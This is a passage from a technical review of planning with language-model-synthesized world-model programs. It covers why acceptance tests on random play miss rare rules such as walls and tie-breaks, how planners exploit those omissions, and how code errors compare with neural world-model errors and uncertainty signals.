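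Only the total number of play-throughs matters for this kind of error, so splitting 80 into two groups of 40 is no better than using all 80 both to write the program and to test it. A fresh sample does protect against programs that fit their own data too closely. *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a follow-up from August, gives an extreme example. A simulated craft stops whenever it enters a ring-shaped zone. One synthesized program had no rule for the ring, only a line that stopped the craft at the exact coordinates of the single contact in its sample.

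Of 214 programs in that study that passed on their own sample, 121 failed on a fresh one, always at a contact with the ring. In the earlier study of the cart, the pendulum and the sticky patches, only 40 of 650 failed. But many of those 650 were written from complete descriptions, and none of those failed.

A fresh sample also supports a guarantee. Suppose a random play-through runs into an error in the finished program with probability greater than ε. The chance that the program survives N fresh play-throughs is then less than e^(−εN). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that a program that passes has an error rate of at most

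ln(1/δ) / N

Aguilar Martín proves a bound on the error rate of functions that infer hidden cards, but the argument works for any program whose errors show up whenever a play-through reaches them. At 95% confidence, 40 clean play-throughs limit the error rate to 7.5% per play-through, while five limit it only to 60%. If the synthesizer has already seen the play-throughs, the bound has to allow for every program it might have written. The number of play-throughs must then exceed the program's length in bits, which is around 10,000 even for a short program.

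Testing on random games limits how often errors occur in random play, but a planner may reach them much more often. If a game has at most b choices per move and d moves, the planner can reach an error up to bᵈ times as often. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, this factor is 3⁸ = 6,561. After 8,000 random games without an error, errors affect at most 0.04% of random games. Multiplying that limit by 6,561 gives more than 100%, so the tests don't limit how often the planner could reach an error.

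### Tighter tolerances and a partial guarantee

Tests of physical simulations usually allow a small numerical error, but tightening this tolerance doesn't help to find a missing wall. A program without the wall makes no error until contact, and then makes a large one. Aguilar Martín varied the tolerance from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, and the share of random runs that exposed the error barely changed. Only very gentle contacts produce errors smaller than the tolerance, and the share of runs whose only contacts are this gentle shrinks at least as fast as the square of the tolerance.

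The tolerance does matter for small errors that affect every step. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program with 3% too much drag passed almost every time and one with double the drag never passed, though neither lost anything in play. A program without the wall lost nearly everything in play, yet it passed 67% of the time, far more often than the harmless program with double the drag.

Passing a test can rule out large errors between the sampled points if neither the program nor the environment changes too abruptly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. If f and f̂ both have constant L, the difference between them changes by at most 2L per unit of distance. So if they differ by η at one point, they differ by more than ε everywhere within a distance of

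(η − ε) / 2L

At the missing wall, the cart's predicted velocity is off by 4.2. If L were 5.77 and the tolerance 0.01, an error this large would exceed the tolerance everywhere within a radius of 0.36, and a test with enough runs passing nearby would find it. Aguilar Martín used this reasoning to certify a region where the 40-run test would almost certainly catch an error of that size for any L up to 5.77.

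However, only 1.9% of the queries made by the planner that exploited the missing wall fell in the certified region, because the test's random runs rarely went where the planner was searching. The certificate wouldn't apply to the wall in any case. Hitting the wall cuts the cart's velocity to zero in one step, whatever its speed, so the true transition function jumps there and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

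### When random play was enough

In several games, the program that passed the test was also correct. The clearest case is tic-tac-toe, where a program passed a test on random games and Aguilar Martín then checked it in every reachable position and found it correct in everything a search needs.

Larger games can't be checked completely, so Aguilar Martín compared programs' accuracy on positions from random play with their accuracy on positions that tree search visits. The games were a 6×6 version of tic-tac-toe, the chess-like game without the piece-count rule, and Trike, in which players place discs and move a shared pawn. Two language models each wrote five programs per game from complete rules. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed the test, and their accuracy on the two sets of positions never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. No program that passed was seriously wrong where the planner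 searched.

Kuhn poker, played with three cards, is small enough for random games to cover reliably. It has 12 situations that a player can tell apart, and even the rarest comes up in 8.3% of random games. The chance that 80 random games miss any of them is at most 0.3%. Leduc poker has 576 such situations, and covering them all reliably would take about 27,000 games.

Aguilar Martín also looked for rules that random play rarely triggers but that matter to a good player. None of the first six candidates was both:

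| Game | Added rule | Random games it decides | Effect on a planner that doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Last player to move on a full board wins | 0% | None |
| Connect Four | Four in a row using a corner loses | 3% | Weak |
| Connect Four | Filling the top centre square wins | 12% | Strong |
| Connect Four | Three in a column in the centre wins | 23% | Strong |
| Connect Four | A 2×2 square wins | 38% | Strong |
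| Chess-like game | Getting an infantry piece through wins | 75% | Strong |

Random players in these games also reached everything that a planner could force. A sample of forty random games would miss the rule that comes up in 12% of games only 0.6% of the time. A sample of five, the number Lehrach and colleagues use, would miss it 53% of the time, although their synthesizer can also read the rules.

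Aguilar Martín designed the piece-count rule, the seventh candidate, to be both rare and important. It decides 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players, who often manoeuvre until the move limit. This proves that such rules can exist, but six failed candidates and one deliberate construction are weak evidence of how common they are in games that people play.

### Errors that no sample can expose

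Every omitted rule discussed so far had some chance of appearing in the sample, but the ring experiments include an error for which that chance is zero.

The ring has an inner radius of 3.5 and an outer radius of 5, and a large reward lies at its centre. If the craft's next position would be inside the ring, it stays where it is and loses all its speed. The ring is 1.5 units thick and the craft moves at most 1 unit per step, so it can't jump across. A program that treats the whole disc as a stopping zone is wrong about the hole in the middle. But a craft that starts outside never reaches the hole, just as it never reaches the inside of the sticky patch, either in a test run or in the planner's simulations. The program therefore passes every test, however long, and its play cost is exactly zero.

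Aguilar Martín proves that if a program is certain to pass tests of any size, it must be right wherever the player used in the tests can go, except in a set of cases with probability zero. The program can be wrong in any way everywhere else.

A program with no ring is more dangerous. About 3% of random runs touch the ring, so there is a 28% chance that none of the runs in a 40-run test will touch it. The planner then heads for the reward and gets stuck at the edge. Aguilar Martín compared the two wrong programs after cutting a channel through the ring or moving the starting point. A play cost of 1 means the planner does as badly as random actions, and a higher play cost means it does worse.

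| Channel through the ring | Start | Play cost with no ring | Play cost with a filled disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Facing the start | Outside | 0.022 | 0.343 |
| On the far side | Outside | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| None | Inside | 0.000 | 1.769 |

A channel facing the start removes almost all the harm from omitting the ring, because the planner's direct route to the reward now works. It also makes the filled disc harmful, because the planner misses a reward it could have reached. Random runs can now expose the filled disc too, because some enter the channel. If the craft starts inside the hole, the filled disc gets 97% of transitions wrong and would fail any test immediately.

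With the channel on the far side, the results match those for the closed ring. None of 400 random runs got through the channel, and the planner didn't find it either. When Aguilar Martín doubled the channel's width, random runs still missed it, but a scripted controller programmed with the channel's location got inside in all 100 episodes. A planner that could find that route under the true rules would lose the reward if it used the filled-disc program, even though that program had passed a test based on random runs.

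## Experiments that measured the damage

Measuring how much a faulty program hurts play requires running the same planner twice in the true environment, once searching with the true rules and once with the faulty program. Aguilar Martín did this for a board game and, in a second paper, for three simulated machines. The planner lost a moderate amount of performance in the board game and almost all of it on the machines.

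### A missing tie-break rule

The board game is the chess-like one with the 100-move limit. Lehrach and colleagues devised the base version, in which each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5×5 board and wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added the rule that settles games by piece count if they reach the limit. When asked about the base game, GPT-5.4 answered that it didn't know the rules, so the programs it writes for this game probably don't come from memory.

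The main experiment involved no language model. Aguilar Martín wrote the faulty model by hand, omitting only the piece-count rule, so that nothing else could explain a difference in results. Both players ran 600 simulations per move and took turns going first. The opponent always searched with the true rules, and a referee enforced them. A draw counts as half a win.

| Model the player searches with | Games | Win rate | Play cost |
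|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 2,400 | 0.495 | – |
| Hand-written, no piece-count rule | 2,400 | 0.404 | 0.091 |
| Synthesized from incomplete rules (9 of 20 passed) | 1,080 | 0.345 | 0.154 |
| Synthesized from complete rules (20 of 20 passed) | 2,400 | 0.471 | 0.024 |

Without the rule, the player lost 1.6 games for every one it won. Across 20 batches of games, the loss in play ranged from zero (in two batches) to 0.19. Treating each batch as one observation gives a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117 for the mean. An earlier run with only five batches gave an estimate of 0.131, so a short run can be quite inaccurate about the size of the effect.

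The lower half of the table covers programs written by GPT-5.4 mini. Nine of the 20 programs written from the incomplete description passed the acceptance test. All nine then did worse in play, by between 0.11 and 0.19. Aguilar Martín suggests that they lost more than the hand-written model because a synthesized program can have faults besides the missing rule. That is plausible, but the programs written from complete rules lost only 0.024. Adding this to the 0.091 gives 0.115, which leaves part of the 0.154 unexplained.

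### Why state accuracy hid the loss

Aguilar Martín also measured state accuracy, the share of positions on which a program matches the true game on everything a planner might query. The accepted programs scored above 98% on the positions that their own planners visited.

The score is high because the missing rule affects few positions. The two sets of rules differ only when a game reaches the move limit with unequal numbers of pieces, which happens in fewer than 1% of visited positions. In a sample of 10,000 positions, a program could get all of these wrong and still score over 99%. But each of them ends a game, and the program gets the winner wrong.

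The way the positions were collected also hides the problem. They came from games the planner played against itself, and two equal players tend to keep equal numbers of pieces, so positions where one player was ahead seldom came up. In the actual matches, the opponent knew the rule and could play to be a piece ahead at move 100.

This also means that the 0.091 loss in play combines model exploitation with two other effects. A player that is behind may steer for the move limit because its program overrates that ending, which is exploitation. A player that is ahead passes up a real gain because it doesn't aim for that ending, and the opponent also uses the rule against it.

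Aguilar Martín found a more extreme loss in Beacon, a tiny game with hidden information built for the purpose. The faulty function, again written by hand, infers the hidden state from a player's observations. It passed all 8,156 checks on random play. The planner that relied on it lost every game, while a planner with the correct function won half.

### A cart that drives at a missing wall

Aguilar Martín's machines have no opponent, so whatever the planner loses comes from its own model. The simplest is the cart, which starts near position 0 on a straight track. At each of 80 steps, the planner pushes it left or right with a force between −1 and 1. Positions from −6 leftwards pay a small reward of 0.3 per step, and positions from 12 rightwards pay 1.0. A wall stands between the start and the larger reward. With the wall at position 8, one step of the simulation amounts to this:

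```python
def step(x, v, a):                        # position, velocity, push
    a = max(-1.0, min(1.0, a))
    v2 = v + (3.0 * a - 0.3 * v) * 0.1
    x2 = x + v2 * 0.1
    if x2 >= 8.0:                         # the wall
        return [8.0, 0.0]
    return [x2, v2]
```

The faulty program lacks the two lines about the wall and is otherwise identical.

With the true model, the planner goes left. A cart pushed steadily left reaches the small reward in about 22 steps, and the remaining 58 steps at 0.3 each add up to 17.4. Aguilar Martín measured an average return of 17.77.

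With the faulty program, going right looks far better. On an open track, the cart would reach the large reward in about 33 steps and earn nearly 50 by the end of the episode. The planner therefore drives right, and the cart hits the wall and stops. The program predicts that a full push will move the cart to 8.03 and that steady pushing will bring it to the large reward in another 18 steps, but the actual cart stays at 8.00. The planner searches again from the same position, gets the same answer and pushes right until the episode ends. The average return was 0.02.

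This closely fits the definition of model exploitation because the program overstated the result of going right, and the planner wouldn't have gone right otherwise. With the true model, the same planner never touched the wall in 20 episodes at any of the seven wall positions tested, but with the faulty program it hit the wall in every episode at every position.

The other two machines gave the same result:

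- The pendulum has a hard stop on one side, with the larger reward beyond it. Aguilar Martín tried six positions for the stop. The planner earned 20.08 with the true model and between 0.01 and 1.23 with a program that lacked the stop. The pendulum ended up against the stop in every episode.
- In the patch field, a craft moves around a plane and the planner chooses its heading. Two round sticky patches lie between the start and a large reward, and a smaller reward lies near the start. Across nine layouts, the planner earned between 17.7 and 20.9 with the true model. With a program that lacked both patches, it flew straight at the large reward, froze at the edge of a patch and earned nothing.

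Aguilar Martín designed all three machines to bring out this failure, so the results are close to a worst case. In every setting, an obstacle stands between the start and the bigger reward. The rewards cover broad areas because the random-shooting planner couldn't stop precisely on a small target. The friction is strong enough that a push takes full effect within the few seconds the planner looks ahead.

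### Whether the planner does worse than random

On these machines, the play cost is

(J_true − J_model) / (J_true − J_random)

where each J is an average return in the true environment, for a planner with the true model, a planner with the faulty program and an agent that acts at random. Most of the cart's values were about 1.03, just above the 1 that random actions would give, which suggests that planning with the faulty program is worse than not planning at all. But each value came from only 20 episodes, and random actions earned just 0.53 on average, so a few lucky episodes can decide the comparison.

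Aguilar Martín reran one setting of each machine for 100 episodes, using the same starting conditions for all three agents:

| Machine | Return lost | Play cost (95% interval) | Average lead of random actions over the faulty program | Episodes in which random actions did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, wall at 8 | 17.72 | 1.014 (1.001 to 1.033) | 0.25 | 14 |
| Pendulum, stop at 1.4 radians | 19.96 | 0.996 (0.996 to 0.997) | −0.08 | 7 |
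| Patch field | 19.75 | 1.044 (1.020 to 1.075) | 0.83 | 100 |

The large loss appeared on all three machines, but the claim that the planner did worse than random held up only on the patch field. On the cart, random actions earned more on average because a few episodes happened to drift to the small reward. The best random episode earned 10.58, while the median earned 0.0005. The planner, stuck at the wall, earned more than the random agent in 86 of the 100 episodes.

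The planner with the faulty program could beat random actions because the large reward increases gradually as the cart nears 12, so a cart stuck at the wall still collects a little of it. With the wall at 10, this came to 0.94 per episode, more than the random average of 0.53. When Aguilar Martín made the large reward drop off faster, the planner with the faulty program fell below the random average at every setting of the cart and the pendulum. The shape of the reward thus affects the comparison with random actions but hardly changes the loss compared with the true model.

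The patch-field average should also be interpreted with care, because returns for the planner with the true model varied widely, with a median of 17.0 and a maximum of 41.6. They varied because the planner sometimes found a way around the patches to the large reward, which could not be reached by the straight route planned with the faulty program.

### When a language model writes the program

In those tests Aguilar Martín removed the rule by hand. To see whether the whole process produces the same failure, Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini the cart's equations without the wall, along with sets of 40 random runs. Each set served as both the examples and the acceptance test, and each model had its own 20 sets.

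The wall did not appear in 20 of the 40 samples. The 20 programs written from those samples all passed the test but lacked the wall, and the planner drove into it every time. The average play cost was 0.999. With 20 failures in 20 samples, the true failure rate is at least 83% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.4 also worked from the ten wall-free samples that the smaller model had received, and it failed on all ten.

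On the pendulum, all 15 samples failed, with a play cost of 0.995. On the patch field, only four programs came from samples that had missed both patches. All four passed, and the planner got stuck each time. Small checks with Qwen and Claude models produced the same failure.

The mathematics is enough to show that the sample couldn't reveal the wall. The experiment also showed that the language models didn't guess the wall from general knowledge, and that the planner then ran into it every time. The models had little reason to guess it, since the description gave exact equations and no hint of an obstacle. When the description mentioned the wall, all 40 programs were exact at the first attempt, and the planner did as well as with the true model.

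### Evidence from other groups

All these measurements come from one author, who built or modified each environment to include a rule that rarely applied but carried a large penalty. No one has measured how often synthesized programs miss such rules in other environments. Other groups have compared a program's accuracy with the results of planning with it, but this is less direct evidence of exploitation because a low return can have other causes.

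Dainese and colleagues measured both the accuracy of the programs and the returns from planning with them on their 18 control tasks. They scaled returns so that 0 is the return from random actions and 1 is the return the same planner gets with the true environment as its model. For programs written by GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy averaged 0.91 and return averaged 0.81 on tasks with a fixed set of actions. On tasks with continuous actions, mostly simulated robots, the averages were 0.40 and 0.26.

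They also tested a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which the player has to use a manual to work out which item defeats which monster. The results in the WorldCoder rows come from their own reimplementation of WorldCoder.

| Language model and method | Calls to the model | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GIF-MCTS | 50 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
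| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 50 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 10 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the perfectly accurate program matched the return from planning with the true game. Among the imperfect programs, higher accuracy did not reliably bring a higher return. For example, the WorldCoder program with 0.64 accuracy did no better than the one with 0.33. Each return is an average over ten episodes with a standard error of up to 0.19, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

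Dainese and colleagues often trace the gap to wrong predictions about when an episode ends. Successful endings are rare in the recordings, and a program that fails to recognize them gives the planner no reward to aim for. This is close to the opposite of exploitation, in which the planner pursues a reward that the program wrongly predicts. Their averages don't separate the two kinds of error.

They also write that accuracy is always higher than return, but this is true only of the averages. GPT-4 Turbo's program for Blackjack had an accuracy of 0.93 and a return of 0.41, while its program for Reacher, a simulated robot arm, had an accuracy of 0.42 and a return of 0.88. Reacher's accuracy is probably lower than its return because the accuracy score requires an exact match. A physics program that is slightly off at every step keeps failing that check but can still rank plans in the right order.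 The figures for single tasks are rough. Raw scores elsewhere in the paper imply a return of about −0.1 instead of 0.41 for Blackjack, and 0.61 instead of 0.99 for the pole-balancing task CartPole.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* compares planning with different world models in the same environment, a simulated software team. The score after 12 steps is the work shipped, minus bugs, minus half the accumulated technical debt. Planning with an exact program scored 7.5 and planning with a language model's guesses scored 0.0, but the language model's unreadable replies make its score hard to interpret.

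A wider comparison in the same paper avoids the problem of unreadable replies by using models trained on 10,000 recorded steps. A small neural network predicted 70% of test transitions exactly, and planning with it scored −2.6. A Koopman model, which fits linear dynamics to transformed variables, predicted 75% and scored 5.6. The scores differed widely even though the accuracies were similar, which suggests that it matters which transitions a model gets wrong. But none of the faulty models was a program, so the comparison doesn't measure the damage from a faulty program.

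Some agents are designed to handle plans that fail outside the program. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes one called TheoryCoder. It makes a high-level plan, such as "move to the flag", and then runs breadth-first search in a synthesized Python program to find the individual moves. It carries out those moves in the actual game and sends any mismatch between the predicted and real transitions back to the language model.

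*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked predictions during play in four Atari games. A language model wrote a program for each game. Before every decision, the researchers held each available action for 8 frames (16 in the skiing game), both in the program and in a copy of the real game. They counted a prediction as correct if the player ended on exactly the same pixel in both. Another language model then saw the program's previews and chose an action.

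Researchers compared three sources of previews: their own programs, an earlier method that combines many small programs, and a language model that predicts states directly. In 56 pairs that differed in accuracy on the chosen actions, the more accurate source did better in 16, tied in 28, and did worse in 12. This is weak evidence that accuracy helped.

The game scores are also too noisy to measure damage. For comparison, the researchers gave the planner previews from the real game instead of the synthesized program. Across 20 combinations of game and planner, the planner scored lower with these perfect previews in seven and higher in only four.

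Some previews misled the planner. The programs have no randomness, so they can't represent enemies that move unpredictably, and an action that looks safe in the preview can fail in the game. But there is little sign that the planner favoured actions the program predicted badly. If it had, the program should have predicted the chosen actions less accurately than the rest. Its predictions for the chosen actions were more accurate than for the average action in 14 of the 20 combinations, and less accurate in only three. Five of the 14 come from the game Alien, where the average leaves out two easy actions. A language model choosing among a handful of previews also searches far less than a planner that compares hundreds of action sequences, so it has fewer chances to find an error that favours a bad plan.

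## How errors in code differ from errors in neural models

The cart program that omitted the wall was wrong by 4.2 units of velocity at the wall and matched the true cart to machine precision everywhere else. A typical neural network is instead slightly off almost everywhere, and where it is badly off, the error usually builds up gradually. Planners can exploit both kinds of model, but a test that catches one kind of error may miss the other.

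### Why a smooth model can't confine a large error to a small region

The Lipschitz constant L, which came up earlier in connection with test coverage, limits how steeply a function can change. If the true transition function and the model both have a constant of at most L, the gap between them shrinks by at most 2L per unit of distance. A model that is wrong by η at one point is therefore wrong by more than a tolerance ε throughout a ball of radius (η − ε)/2L around it. Aguilar Martín turns this into a minimum volume. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the ball is a cube with sides of length (η − ε)/L. The cart has three input coordinates (position, velocity and push), so the region of disagreement has a volume of at least ((η − ε)/L)³. To squeeze the error into a region of volume V, the functions need

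L ≥ (η − ε) / V^(1/3)

If the error is 4.2 and the tolerance is 0.01, L must be at least 42 for a region of volume 0.001, and at least 419 for a region of volume one millionth. At the edge of the permitted inputs, part of the cube falls outside and doesn't count, but this lowers the required L by at most half.

This limit does not apply to the program with the missing wall, because the true function jumps at the wall and so has no finite L. The program can be exact up to the wall and wrong by 4.2 immediately beyond it.

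The jump also causes trouble for a smooth model whose training data include the wall. The correct next velocity might be 4.2 just short of contact and 0 just past it. A program can make this jump with an `if` statement, but a model with Lipschitz constant L has to change more gradually. If its predictions are within ε of the correct values on both sides, the drop must be spread over a strip at least (4.2 − 2ε)/L wide, and some predictions inside that strip will be wrong.

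Neural networks can still make local errors. An ordinary network has a finite L, but unless training keeps L small, the network can become steep enough to approximate a wall closely. The result doesn't cover networks with hard switches, such as a gate that selects one of several sub-networks or a learned trigger that resets the state. A smooth error can also be zero outside some region, provided the region is large enough.

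A missing branch in a program does not always produce a sharp error. If a motor's output stops increasing once the commanded push reaches a limit, the true function has a kink there but no jump. A program without that rule is only slightly wrong just above the limit, and its error grows as the commanded push increases.

### Four learners and one wall

Aguilar Martín compared four learners on the cart with its wall at position 8. All four used the same two samples, each containing 40 random runs (3,200 transitions). The cart never touched the wall in one sample and touched it four times in the other.

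The first learner was a linear regression, and the second was a neural network with eight hidden units. The third, a fitted threshold rule, already contained the cart's equations of motion and only had to estimate where the cart stops. The fourth was a language model that wrote code. In the table, 0 means correct to machine precision.

| Learner | Wall contacts in sample | Largest error away from the wall | Error at the wall | Passes the test at tolerance 0.01 |
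|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.18 | Yes |
| Linear regression | 4 | 0.012 | 4.17 | No |
| Small neural network | 0 | 0.050 | 4.20 | No |
| Small neural network | 4 | 0.049 | 4.19 | No |
| Threshold rule | 0 | 0 | About 4.2 | Yes |
| Threshold rule | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Synthesized code | 0 | 0 | About 4.2 | Yes |
| Synthesized code | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ changes none of the results in the last column.

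If the sample contains no contacts with the wall, the regression, the threshold rule and the code all pass the test and predict that the cart will go through the wall. The earlier argument about samples implies this for any learner.

The four contacts affect the learners very differently. Away from the wall, the cart's motion is exactly linear, so the regression can fit it perfectly. The four transitions in which the velocity drops to zero don't fit the same line. Including them shifts the least-squares coefficients, which changes every prediction the model makes. The largest error away from the wall grows by twelve orders of magnitude, while the error at the wall falls only from 4.18 to 4.17.

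The neural network has a similar background error with or without the contacts, and it never learns the wall. But it has only eight hidden units, and a larger network would fit better, so these two rows are weak evidence about modern neural world models.

The threshold rule matched the code. It recovered the wall's exact position from three contacts, and a planner using it did as well as with the true model. Success here depended on the learner being able to represent a hard boundary, and a model can do this without being a program.

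The language model and the threshold rule also had an advantage in this comparison. The equations of motion were included in the language model's instructions and built into the threshold rule, while the regression and the network had to learn them from data. Some of the code's accuracy away from the wall therefore comes from copying the equations it was given.

Code has the advantage that nobody has to choose the form of the rule beforehand, but the language model still has to find the rule. On the patch field, Aguilar Martín told GPT-5.4 that the obstacles were circles, but not where they were or how large. GPT-5.4 recovered the obstacles from none of 20 samples. A simple least-squares fit, given the same form, located the nearer circle to within 0.1 in 12 of the 20.

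### Small errors everywhere against one missing wall

Researchers studying learned models have mostly worried about small errors that affect every prediction. To compare such errors with a missing wall, Aguilar Martín ran 300 acceptance tests on each faulty model, with 40 random runs per test and a tolerance of 0.01, and then planned with the model for 20 episodes. In the last two rows below, the true cart has a zone of extra drag around position 4 that fades out smoothly, and the model lacks it. A play cost of 1 again means that the planner loses its whole gain over random actions.

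| Error in the model | Random runs that expose it | Tests passed | Play cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall (true wall at 4) | 13.5% | 0.3% | 1.03 | Exploitable, nearly always caught |
| No wall (true wall at 8) | 1.0% | 67% | 1.03 | Exploitable, usually missed |
| Drag 3% too high | 0.01% | 99.7% | 0 | Missed, harmless |
| Drag doubled | 100% | 0% | 0 | Caught, harmless |
| No zone of mild extra drag | 18% | 0% | 0 | Caught, harmless |
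| No zone of strong extra drag | 20% | 0% | −0.75 | Caught, planner did better without it |

In play, the returns with either drag error were identical to those with the true model, so the errors presumably never changed which plan the planner ranked highest. The missing wall did change the ranking, because it made an unreachable reward look reachable.

The missing drag zones are local errors without a sharp edge. Random runs exposed them slightly more often than they exposed a missing wall at the same position. This fits the volume argument, since a smooth error of a given size has to spread out, so more runs pass through it.

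The drag errors may not be harmless in other tasks. The cart's rewards cover wide stretches of track, and the same errors would matter more in a task that required stopping at an exact point. A neural network's errors also vary more from one action sequence to the next than those caused by a wrong drag coefficient, so a planner can favor a sequence because of its errors.

### How planners exploit neural models

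Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a simple account of this choice. Their planners look for the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal, so a lower cost is better. The predicted cost of a plan is its real cost plus an error. Suppose that the errors average zero, have a typical size σ and are unrelated to the real costs. If the planner compares N plans and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, that plan's real cost exceeds the best available by at most

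2σ√(2 ln N)

on average. An error shared by every plan doesn't count towards σ.

The bound is 8.2σ for 4,500 plans and 8.9σ for 18,000, so when errors are spread over every plan, their size matters far more than the number of plans searched. When a program has a bug, the number of plans mainly determines whether the search finds one that triggers it. The formula assumes a fixed list of plans, which the cross-entropy method doesn't have, so Jia and colleagues treat the bound as a prediction to test.

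One study examined planner failures on tasks with a known solution. If the model scored the known solution better than anything the planner had tried, the search had missed a good plan. Otherwise, the model had scored the plans wrongly. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search had missed a good plan in 29 of 34 failures with one neural model and 23 of 28 with another. Many failures of neural planners are therefore not model exploitation.

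On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures with the first model were misjudgements. The cost function was sound, since it ranked a success ahead of a failure 94% of the time when the researchers applied it to actual outcomes. On predicted outcomes it did so 54% of the time, close to chance. Among plans for the same task, the figures were 98% on actual outcomes and 25% on predicted ones, so the cost function usually ranked the failed plan higher when it used predictions.

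A search four times as large found plans with a better predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with one model and rose from 27 to 34 with the other, and the rise could be chance. Another test used each model to pick one of 30 recorded action sequences. The chosen sequences solved 84 or 87 of 168 new tasks, depending on the model, while averaging the 30 sequences without using a model solved 127.

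Jia and colleagues also made a model worse only by rounding its numbers more coarsely. On PushT, misjudgements accounted for 22% of the first model's failures at full precision, 80% with 6-bit numbers, and 100% with 3-bit numbers. Many small inaccuracies were enough to make the planner prefer bad plans, even though no rule was missing from the network.

Neural models also allow gradient-based search, which ordinary Python code doesn't. A network is differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a slight change in each action would affect the predicted score, then adjust all the actions to improve it. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the predicted distance to the goal with the actual distance while such a planner worked. In a maze task, the gap grew as planning went on. The cross-entropy method, which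 doesn't use gradients, showed almost no gap with the same model.

One remedy tested was to run the planner's action sequences in the true simulator and train the network on the results. The other was adversarial training, which shifts the state and action in each recorded step slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error. The network is then trained to predict the original next state from the shifted inputs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

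| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on the planner's own runs | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | Not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training a neural model on the planner's own runs is the closest equivalent to showing a synthesizer the plan that failed, but it did not help on two of three tasks. Adversarial training worked better, apparently because it smoothed the model's predictions and removed many of the false optima that had trapped the planner. Success rose even on the two tasks that involve getting past walls, where smoothing might have been expected to blur real boundaries.

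*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) addresses a related weakness through the design of its planner. The planner adjusts imagined states as well as actions, and a small change to a state can make the network's prediction wrong. The method therefore blocks gradients through the network's state inputs and lets them flow only through the actions.

In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) isolated a single planning decision and varied how many times the planner revised its plan. The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with four revisions, 8 with eight and 7 with twelve. In the two cases that turned from success to failure, the extra revisions had cut the predicted cost by about 48% and 65%. But both cases came from the same scene, out of eight tested, and the experiment doesn't establish that the model's errors caused the failures.

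### Signals of doubt

Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained several networks on the same data and treated disagreement between them as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. Planners can then penalize plans that depend on uncertain predictions. Researchers have more recently studied how well such signals identify errors.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a network with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from simulated control tasks. Its errors were concentrated in situations rare in the training data. For example, when shown an unfamiliar maze, such a model may redraw it with the walls of a maze from its training set.

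In a test on 9,000 held-out sequences, three signals each had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with a neural world model's actual prediction error. The first is how much the results differ when the model generates the next prediction several times from different random seeds. The second is how much the predicted frame changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The third is how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of its generation.

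Those sequences came from recordings of the training tasks. A planner picks the sequences that score best in the model, and a signal that works on average recordings may work less well on the planner's choices. Hansen and Wang used one of the signals to choose which data to collect on ten new tasks. With 50 extra runs per task, the planning score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 for data from experts or human players. Each score comes from only three episodes per task.

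Hansen and Wang conclude that these neural-model errors come mainly from missing data. Agrawal and colleagues found that extra data from the planner's own runs often didn't help, and focused instead on the shape of the network's predictions. The two results may be compatible, because the settings differed. Hansen and Wang's new tasks were entirely absent from the original training data, and their planner used the cross-entropy method. Agrawal and colleagues' model had already been trained on its tasks and had to withstand a planner that follows gradients.

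In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's own uncertainty, or disagreement between models, is least reliable where data are scarce, which is where a warning matters most. They instead check the world model using two other networks. The first, trained partly on videos without recorded actions, proposes a plausible future state. The second infers which action would lead there, using only the parts of the scene that the action affects. The world model then predicts the result of that action, and a mismatch with the proposed state suggests an error.

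Collecting data where the mismatch was largest made training about twice as sample-efficient across nine tasks and improved the resulting policies by about 22%. In a grid world, it also reduced prediction error more than choosing data by uncertainty did. These results support the argument about blind spots only indirectly, because the researchers used the check to choose training data, not to stop bad plans.

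The cart example shows how models in an ensemble can share a blind spot. Linear regressions fitted to runs in which the cart never touches a wall all recover almost exactly the same equations, so they would all make nearly the same wrong prediction at position 8. Neural networks' predictions might differ there, since networks often extrapolate differently from one another, but this isn't guaranteed.

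A single program gives no indication of uncertainty. It returns a next state in the same way whether the test has run the relevant line of code a thousand times or never. Asking for several programs may not reveal a missing rule either, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both left out the wall on all ten of the wall-free samples they shared. Comparing programs would work better for invented rules. Of 62 pendulum programs that correctly included the real stop, four added a second one, three at −2.0 radians and one at −1.4, which the other 58 would have contradicted.

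### The balance

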